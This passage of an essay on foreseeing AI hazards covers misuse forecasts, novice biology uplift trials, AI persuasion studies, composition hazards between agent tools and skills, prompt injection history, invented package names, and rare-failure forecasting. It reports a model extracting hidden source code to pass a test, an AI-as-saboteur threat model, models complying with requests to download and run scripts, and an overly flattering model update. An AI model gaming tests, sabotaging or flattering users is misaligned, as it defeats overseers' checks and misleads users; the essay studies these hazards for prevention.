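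On hacking, the 2018 paper predicted that attackers would use AI that learned from experience which attacks worked. It did not describe a general-purpose assistant that would help with an attack if someone gave it a plausible cover story. The evidence for the third row is only an accusation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) identifies Moonshot and DeepSeek as two of the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses.

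The forecast deserves a little less credit for several reasons. A long list of scenarios will include some that come true, and Brundage and colleagues said that theirs were illustrations, not definitive forecasts. Their five-year horizon ended more than two years before the espionage campaign. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the forecast, now runs Anthropic, so the forecast and much of the evidence for it are not fully independent. Investigators who expect certain kinds of misuse will tend to look for them. Still, fairly specific descriptions came years before the events, as the hypothesis predicts for intent hazards.

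### Foreseeing the size of a hazard

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would give unskilled people abilities that used to require skill, with self-aiming rifles as one example. Many governments now worry about a biological version, in which a chatbot coaches a novice through laboratory work that could help produce a dangerous virus. This hazard is easy to describe, but we need evidence to know how much a chatbot adds to what a novice could learn from the internet.

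In the computer-based tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Results in a physical laboratory were different. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence.

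The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models finished it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did better on some intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the others. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

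Hong and colleagues had also asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) what would happen. The forecasters expected 27% of the group with models and 12% of the other group to finish, or about 21 and nine people. They greatly underestimated how hard the laboratory work was, but it is less clear whether they overestimated how much the models would help. Their figures imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely. After pooling the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.3 for the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which just includes the forecasters' ratio. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

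So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and participants did not have to join the tasks into one project. But newer models may help more, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

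Propagandists and swindlers both rely on persuasion, and researchers forecast this kind of hazard early too. When the 2018 forecast came out, its lead author, Miles Brundage, told the University of Cambridge that people should consider the implications of superhuman persuasion. *Artificial Influence* (2023) listed reasons to expect it. An AI system could draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, would never tire, and would often cost less than a person.

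In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, Claude persuaded people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity and raised over three times as much extra money as professional canvassers did.

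The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to have come mainly from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Slowing it down also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so a propagandist could lie without being much less persuasive.

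The effect also faded over the next five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI systems and from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4 for the human persuaders. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and a propagandist would struggle to get that much attention from strangers. The access step of the threat model may therefore limit propaganda more than the quality of the argument does. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness.

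Knowing the kind of hazard does not tell a forecaster whether an estimate of its size is too high or too low. The biology forecasters expected far more people to succeed than did. Anthropic had predicted that AI's hacking abilities would grow, but when its investigators found the espionage campaign, the speed and scale of the growth stood out to them.

### Where intent is a poor guide

Some AI hazards involve no attacker. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as AI developers who neglect safety to keep up with each other. One of them, Allan Dafoe, wrote about these structural risks with Zwetsloot a year later. An analyst who asked who might attack Uber's self-driving car would probably have worried about vandals and hackers, but would have missed the disabled brake, because nobody attacked the car.

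Threat models also work badly when the attacker wants something new. The usual list of aims, drawn from the history of crime and war, doesn't cover an AI system that acts against its own developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a threat model for sabotage in which the AI itself is the actor. Analysts cannot look up what such an actor has wanted in the past, so they have to examine the incentives in its training and its behaviour in tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught extracting hidden source code, did so to pass a test, an unusual motive for theft.

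Analysts can also misjudge familiar attackers. They often rank attackers by technical skill and worry less about the unskilled. Anthropic questioned this assumption after studying 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If AI supplies the skill, analysts who leave amateurs out of their threat models will miss some attackers who are now dangerous.

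The steps of an attack are often harder to foresee than its aim, because some routes exist only once people have connected one system to another. The hospital can guess that someone will try to jump the waiting list, but it cannot foresee that a doctored referral letter would work until it knows that the agent will read letters from outside, where an attacker can hide instructions (prompt injection). The Russian-linked group reached some of its targets through companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. In another case that Anthropic investigated, criminals stole a company's keys to AI services from its business software vendors and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A threat model written before the company bought AI services could not have included the keys.

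## Hazards that arise when AI is combined with other software

A composition hazard exists in a whole system but in none of its parts. When a hospital's AI agent takes a blank urgency field to mean "not urgent", both the agent and the records program are working as their makers intended, so an engineer who tested either one alone would find nothing to fix.

Many accidents involving several programs do not meet this definition. If the records program erased urgency scores at random, the fault would be in that program alone, and testing it would reveal the fault. The theft of a company's AI keys from its software vendors is a mixed case. The vendors' security presumably had a weakness, but the vendors held the keys only because the company had connected the two systems.

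### Counting the combinations

A system with 100 components contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples. If each test took a minute, an engineer working 40 hours a week would need about two weeks to test the pairs, 67 weeks to test the triples, and 31 years to test the 3,921,225 groups of four. Adding one more component creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples.

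Testing tools in pairs is not always enough. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tools that may each run only in certain zones of a company's network. The first may run in zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Every pair has a zone in common, but no zone allows all three.

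The job is less hopeless than these numbers make it look, because most combinations of components do nothing new. An engineer who knows what each component can do can check combinations of abilities instead. If the 100 components have only eight abilities that matter for safety, there are 28 pairs of abilities, 56 triples, and 256 possible sets. Most of the work is then finding out what each component can actually do.

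### A proof that safety does not compose

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that checking each part of a system separately cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. The proof treats a system as a set of capabilities (things it can do) and rules by which some capabilities produce others. To find everything a system can reach, one applies every rule whose requirements it meets, adds the resulting capabilities, and repeats until nothing new appears. The system is safe if none of its capabilities, original or added, is on a forbidden list.

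Two agents and one rule are enough to show the problem. Spera uses bare symbols, but the hospital can supply the labels.

1. There are three capabilities: reading patient records, sending messages outside the hospital, and leaking a patient's record. Only the last is forbidden.
2. The single rule is that a system which can both read records and send messages can leak a record.
3. Agent A can read records. It cannot send messages, so the rule does not apply and A is safe.
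4. Agent B can send messages. It cannot read records, so B is safe too.
5. Together they can read and send, so the rule applies and they can leak a record.

The smallest possible example has three capabilities, a different one for each agent and the forbidden one. It also needs a rule that requires both agents' capabilities. If every rule required only one capability, anything the pair reached would follow from a single capability that one agent had at the start, and that agent would have reached it alone.

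The proof assumes that the two agents share everything, that capabilities never disappear, and that someone has written down the capabilities, the rules and the forbidden list. It shows what a system could do, not how often such combinations occur or how much harm they cause. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied similar failures for decades.

Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are probably harmless. In Spera's example, a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. Spera had not yet repeated the count on two further collections, and does not claim that any real accident happened this way. There is also a commercial interest, since Spera works at the company Minerva CQ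 and a provisional patent covers the methods.

The result suggests that composition hazards can be foreseen. A computer can carry out the procedure above in time proportional to the size of the rule list, so anyone who had the full list would find the hazard almost at once. The proof shows only that checking each part separately is not enough to find it.

### Older versions of the idea

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s while trying to build systems that kept military secrets. One property they wanted was non-interference, which means that the actions of users with secret clearance don't affect what other users see. In 1988 Daryl McCullough showed that two machines could each have a property of this kind while the system formed by connecting them did not.

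In a simplified version of his example, two machines exchange secret messages. Each sends a random number of them, as likely to be odd as even. At a set moment, each publicly announces whether the total number it has sent and received is odd or even. One machine's announcement reveals nothing about how many secret messages it received, because the random number it sent could have made the total either odd or even.

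Now suppose each machine sends all its messages to the other, and a spy also sends some to the first machine. Both machines count every message that passes between them, so their announcements differ only if the spy sent an odd number. Anyone who compares the announcements learns something about the spy's secret activity, even though both machines work exactly as designed.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other dangerous technologies, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents were bound to happen in systems with both of two properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. He warned that safety devices could make things worse, since each device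 is another part that can interact with the rest.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light went out, which operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had signalled the valve to close. Misled by this and by another instrument, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

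By the definitions used here, someone had foreseen the mechanism more than a year before the accident, though only after a near miss had shown it. This conflicts with Perrow's account, which suggests that nobody could have predicted such a sequence. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. In February 1978 an engineer at the company that had built both reactors wrote a memo warning that operators might repeat the mistake with worse results. The memo counts as foresight because it is dated and specific enough to test, but the company did not pass the warning on to the plants in time.

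### Measuring combinations of agent skills

Agent skills are installable add-ons, typically a file of instructions and sometimes code, that give an AI agent a new ability. People share them through public registries, and security companies usually scan them one at a time. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often two skills that each pass such a scan are dangerous together.

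Researchers tried to download all 5,128 entries they had found in a registry called ClawHub and obtained 1,520 skills. A program searched each skill for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting other programs. The researchers also defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. For example, a skill that can both read files and send data out could be used to steal documents. Any skill that contained a forbidden combination on its own failed the check. The program then looked for forbidden combinations among pairs of the skills that had passed.

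| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Skills examined | 1,520 |
| Skills that passed alone | 651 |
| Pairs of those skills | 211,575 |
| Pairs with at least one forbidden combination | 47,075 (22.25%) |
| Hits, counting each forbidden combination in each pair | 78,878 |
| Estimated real hits | 14,356 |

The program made many mistakes, partly because it searched the written descriptions as well as the code. A phrase such as "no API keys needed" could cause it to flag a skill as handling keys. Wang and colleagues therefore took 20 hits for each forbidden combination, 200 in all, and had two language models judge them. A person then made the final decisions and accepted 39 of the hits.

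When each combination is weighted by how often it occurred, an estimated 18.2% of all hits were real (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). That is about 14,000 real hits in one registry, with an interval of about 8,900 to 21,600. Because some pairs account for several hits, the number of distinct risky pairs is probably nearer 8,600.

The person who judged the hits could see the models' verdicts beforehand, and agreed with them in all 159 cases where the two models gave the same verdict. A reviewer who had not seen the verdicts might have reached a different figure. The count also assumes that an agent can use all its skills in one session with no barriers between them, which is not true of every product.

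Two skills that together make harm possible may never cause any. Wang and colleagues tested this by installing pairs of skills that together let a model download and run a script, then directly asking models to do so. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 issued all the commands in 36 of 39 trials and only the download command in the other three. In a stricter rerun with nine trials per model, Sonnet 4.6 always refused, while Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other.

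The researchers then gave the same request to six models from other companies and varied the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. In this experiment, compliance depended on the request and the choice of model, and the risky pair did not make it more likely. This is a weak test of whether combining skills creates a hazard, though, because the user openly asked for something dangerous.

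*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes test cases in which the danger came from the path between an agent's skills. In one group, one skill could find a target and another could act on it. Attacks almost never succeeded when the agent had only one of these skills, but they succeeded 33.6% of the time when it had both. In another group, the agent had to decide whether to approve a request. Adding text that read like audit findings raised the share of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%, although the text did not tell the agent to approve anything. The researchers designed the dangerous paths themselves, so these rates do not show how common such paths are, but the tests do show that people can describe and test a composition hazard before it harms anyone.

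### Prompt injection

The history of prompt injection, the trick behind the doctored referral letter, goes back to 1988, when the programmer Norm Hardy described what he called the confused deputy. A computer company let its compiler, a program that translates code, write usage statistics to a protected folder that also held the company's billing file. Users could not access that file, but when one user gave its name as the place to store some output, the compiler used the company's permission to carry out the user's instruction and overwrote the billing records.

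Ten years later a security researcher, Jeff Forristal, published an early account of what people now call SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Many websites built their commands by inserting whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed SQL instead of a surname could make the database run it. The website was the deputy here, because it had access to the database that the visitor lacked. Programmers found that they could reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Attacks continued for years because many developers did not use this method.

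After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, they began building products on language models by putting a user's text after their own instructions. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed publicly that a user could make such a product ignore its instructions by telling it to, and the programmer Simon Willison named the problem prompt injection, after SQL injection. In early 2023 other researchers showed that someone other than the user could also inject instructions, by putting them on a web page that an AI assistant would read.

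Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that a complete fix might never come. Recent measurements vary widely. In 27 trials with hidden instructions and 17 more with instructions placed in files, Wang and colleagues never got a model to attempt the harmful action. They also cite a study by the security company Snyk that found prompt injection in 36% of the skills it examined. A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still fail against a new one, so the trial results offer only limited reassurance.

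Nobody seems to have described the problem publicly between 2020 and 2022, while developers were building vulnerable products. It was still foreseeable, because a security engineer who knew about SQL injection could have worked it out from the way those products assembled their text, and could have tested it in a minute. The more serious version, in which an agent with access to someone's email follows instructions on a stranger's web page, had a dated description before many people used such agents.

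### Package names that models invent

Programmers routinely install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register an unused package name, and attackers have long registered misspellings of popular packages' names in the hope that someone will mistype.

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails, which does little harm. But package registries are designed to let people register unused names, so an attacker can register the invented one, and a programmer or agent that follows the model's advice will then install the attacker's code. The hazard requires the model's error, an open registry and a programmer or agent that installs the package without checking it.

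In June 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado described an attack, now called slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a software package under a name that AI models repeatedly invent. He later registered an empty package under one such name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares how often AI models mentioned nonexistent software packages in 2024 and 2026. In 2024, researchers had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models and 21.7% of those mentioned by open-source models did not exist. In 2026, the rates for five leading models ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%, about the same as the best commercial models of 2024. All five had 104 invented names in common, which matters because an attacker needs to guess a name that many people will receive. An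 earlier version of the 2026 study used out-of-date package lists, and checking the live registries lowered its rates by about a fifth.

The rates for models that people run on their own computers are harder to interpret. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detection program classed 179 of 823 package names as invented, but only about half of those were missing from PyPI. The others existed but had suspicious details, and many resembled well-known packages. For example, the program flagged "pil" 36 times, while the established project is called Pillow. A lookalike may install without the error that would alert the programmer to a missing package.

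Attackers do not seem to have rushed to exploit the invented names. *The Range Shrinks* reports that people registered about 1% of them within six months. The rate was no higher for names that had accidentally become public than for unpublished names, which suggests that many of the registrations were coincidences. Lanyado predicted the mechanism correctly, but the forecast could not show how often criminals would use it.

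### Unforeseeable, or only unforeseen

In the hospital case, the records company's manual defined a blank as "not assessed", and the agent's documentation presumably defined it as "not urgent". Anyone who read both could have predicted the error, but the developer's engineers did not foresee it. Each company had only its own document, and the hospital had both but no particular reason to compare them.

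The other cases with a fixed set of parts look similar. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that takes less than a thousandth of a second to compare a new skill with those already installed. Engineers also have step-by-step methods for analysing interactions. All of these need a description of the whole system, so whether a composition hazard is foreseeable with reasonable effort depends largely on whether any one person can get that description.

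Hazards are harder to foresee when an agent chooses its tools while running, because its designers may not have a final list of parts. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to write a summary for executives. It reads a spreadsheet of salaries, collects industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the result to a distribution list. The company had permitted each step, but the sequence sends out private salaries. Jiang and colleagues point out that the sequence depends on the wording of the request and on what each tool returns, so often nobody knows about the unsafe flow until it happens.

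Schneider and colleagues accept that nobody can predict an agent's choices at the start of a session, so they propose checking every combination of tools it might choose. With a catalogue of 32 tools, a program could examine all 4,960 triples in advance. It rejected 90.7% of them under the stricter rules and 47.4% under looser ones. The percentages depend on the particular catalogue, but they show that this kind of foresight requires the company to ban many combinations the agent might have used safely.

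Checking in advance also misses hazards that depend on the data. A file-reading tool is harmless when it opens a lunch menu but dangerous when it opens a legal memo, and the agent may not choose the file until halfway through the job. Schneider and colleagues therefore add a second check while the agent runs. It records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far and stops the session if the agent then tries to use a tool that sends data outside.

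A catalogue does not help much if the agent can write and run its own programs. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no general method can predict whether such an agent will do something dangerous. The paper's basic example is an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting what this agent will do requires knowing whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

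Real agents have time limits and finite memory, so the question can be answered in principle, but finding the answer can take far too long. If an agent remembers the last ten items it saw, and each item can take 100 values, a tester who can only observe the agent may have to check about 100¹⁰ situations, or a hundred billion billion. Franco and Gershenson show that even a tester who can read the agent's full description has no efficient method that works in every case, unless a long-held belief among computer scientists is wrong.

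These are worst cases, and they concern whether a particular agent will do a particular thing. An engineer who looks at Franco and Gershenson's example can see immediately that the agent might run the dangerous program, but she cannot predict whether it will in a given case. Most people who try to prevent accidents are in the same position. The engineer can also remove the dangerous program or stop the agent from running its own programs.

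Designers may be unable to foresee even the mechanism of some composition hazards. For example, an agent that can install skills from a public registry may later use one that hasn't been written yet. Its designers can foresee that it might read private data and send it elsewhere, because that requires only two familiar capabilities, but they cannot foresee a danger that depends on a capability no existing tool has.

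Defences also depend on knowing what each component does. Jiang and colleagues attach to every piece of data a list of places where it may go, and when an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to places on both lists. They tested this on 82 tasks with five models. Attacks succeeded between 25% and 68% of the time without the method, depending on the model, and at most 4.8% of the time with it. The agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. But the method relies on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. In a separate test, it blocked every attack when experts had written the descriptions and only 27.3% of attacks when the descriptions were naive.

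## Hazards that arise from the number of users

The developer of a hospital scheduling agent can test it in a few hospitals, but not in every hospital that will eventually buy it. Some hazards appear only when the number of users grows, even if the agent and the software around it stay the same.

Problems of scale arise through three mechanisms. Failures too rare for testers to see become nearly certain to occur once there are enough conversations. A large user population includes vulnerable people who react to a system in ways its testers would not. When many people rely on one model, effects too small to notice in any single conversation can add up across society.

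### How rare failures become certain

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one out of every million conversations. If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. That chance is about 1% for 10,000 test conversations, so the developer would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but 63% for a million conversations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion conversations a day, this failure would occur about 1,000 times a day.

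If a developer runs n tests and finds no failures, the failure rate p could be as high as about 3/n and still leave a 5% chance of that result. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and statisticians call it the rule of three. Zero failures in 10,000 tests therefore shows only that the rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 300,000 failures a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million conversations without a failure, and a person or a program would have to check them all.

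Published tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, this result is still consistent with a rate of about one in 930.

The chance that a conversation fails depends on what the user asks, but the formula also assumes that it is the same for every conversation. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate for its most likely answers but a rate of 63.9% over 10,000 tries, so testing only the most likely answer did not reveal the difference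 between the two models.

The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every request. Phi-4 had roughly a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but about a one in five chance for the worst paraphrase.

Researchers can estimate such rates without millions of tests. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it misbehaves often, sample its answers, and correct for how much more likely the alteration made each answer. For example, if the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples.

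Reichherzer and colleagues use a related method on models that developers fine-tuned to make a failure rarer. They reverse the effect of the fine-tuning until the failure becomes common, measure it there, and extrapolate back. Of their 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rate found by direct testing. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Both methods need access to the model's internal probabilities and a judge that can recognize the failure, so they work only for failures that someone has already described.

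### Forecasting the worst query

A developer usually wants to know about queries that nobody has sent yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast how the model will respond to the most dangerous of these. They start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to that query shows a particular behaviour. A set of test queries can be informative even if none of them produced a bad answer, because some came closer than others. The method has four steps:

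1. Name the behaviour and collect, say, 1,000 queries of the kind that users will send.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, p, by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). On this scale, the highest scores tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are.
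4. Fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same proportion.

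Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will fall to 2.67 for 10,000 queries, 1.78 for 100,000 and 1.19 for a million, giving probabilities of about 0.2%, 1.7% and 6.5%. The developer should then expect a million users to find a query that works about one time in 15, although the worst query in the test worked one time in 10,000.

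Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each substance, then split these into small evaluation sets and much larger sets that represented public use. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence.

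Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, because that takes little compute, but a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. It also worked fairly well on models that choose between a safe action and a power-seeking one, though only in multiple-choice questions.

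The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation set, while going from 900 queries to a billion would be a million-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but nobody has checked.

The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Even a test set drawn from the right population can mislead if it is small. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from the public would contain about 100. The ten highest scores in the test would come from a different kind of prompt and carry little information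 about the dangerous one.

Something like this seems to happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took people's conversations with ChatGPT that the public dataset WildChat marks as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

They make the forecast more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated release, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A version designed to alter the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

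Training a model against a score risks the problem described by Goodhart's law. The score in the password game covered only the first word of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model trained this way and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the untrained model. However, they trained only on kinds of prompts they already knew about, so their remedy does not help with kinds nobody has thought to include.

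### People whom testers do not resemble

The arithmetic so far covers only failures that anyone could recognize in the model's answer. But the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. A chatbot that agrees with a tester's silly theory about aircraft may only annoy the tester, but if it agrees with someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, it may make a psychotic episode worse.

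OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of acute distress or unhealthy attachment in a given week, but not the number. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
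|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

We cannot add the rows together because some people show more than one kind of sign. The estimates are also uncertain because OpenAI detects these conversations with an imperfect system, and when a condition is rare, even a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases. A system that wrongly flagged one in every 1,400 healthy users would produce a figure of 0.07% even if nobody had psychosis or mania. The system could also miss many real cases, so the estimates may be too high or too low.

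Some people in any population this large will be in distress, so ChatGPT did not cause the distress of all these people. The hazard is in how the model responds to them. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's new model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time. The error rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people would therefore probably overstate the number affected.

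Even if a developer picked 1,000 testers at random from ChatGPT's users, there would be about a 50% chance that none showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Real testers are less representative, as companies mostly use staff and contractors who know they are talking to a machine that may be wrong and who rarely talk to it every night for months.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. By then ChatGPT had 800 million users, and six months had passed since OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

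The size of the vulnerable group was foreseeable, because doctors know roughly how common psychosis is and anyone could have multiplied that rate by the expected number of users. The effect a chatbot will have on these people is harder to foresee. Predicting this depends partly on expert judgment, and the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Drug regulators have a similar problem, which is one reason they keep monitoring medicines after approving them.

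### Many decisions from one model

Some scale hazards arise even when every answer is sound and every user is ordinary. If 300 hospitals use the same scheduling agent and each has two more patients than it can treat one morning, the agent may send all 600 to one surgical centre with 40 free places. An auditor who read any one hospital's records would see a sensible referral.

This version of the hazard is easy to foresee, because a developer could run 300 copies of the agent on the same data and watch where they send people. A slight lean in one direction is harder to foresee. Suppose 1,000 different AI assistants each move their users' opinions on some policy by about two points on a 100-point scale. If the directions are random and independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average shift across society is typically about 2/√1,000, or 0.06 points. If everyone uses one assistant, the average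 shift is the full two points.

Nobody could detect a two-point shift in opinion from a single conversation, because people's opinions differ by far more than that. If opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, an experimenter would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. A company could afford this experiment, but it would first have to suspect the policy that caused the shift.

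Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) explains a 2021 result by Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg. In that result, each of two firms can rank job candidates with its own tool or with a more accurate shared tool. Each firm may rationally choose the shared tool even though both would be better off on average if neither did.

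In an invented example, two hospitals each hire one surgeon, in random order, from three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1. A hospital's own tool ranks all three correctly 38% of the time, and the shared tool does so 41% of the time. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a hospital's own tool and by 0.46 for the shared one. The hospitals' own tools make independent errors. The table gives the average worth of the surgeon a hospital hires.

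| | Other hospital uses its own tool | Other hospital uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| This hospital uses its own tool | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| This hospital uses the shared tool | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each hospital hires better surgeons with the shared tool, whatever the other hospital does. So both adopt it, and each ends up with 2.236 when it could have had 2.241. The loss occurs when a hospital hires second. If both use the shared tool, the second hospital gets the runner-up from the same ranking, with the same errors. With its own tool, it would reassess the remaining candidates and might catch an error. A manager who tested the shared tool in one hospital would correctly find that it was an improvement.

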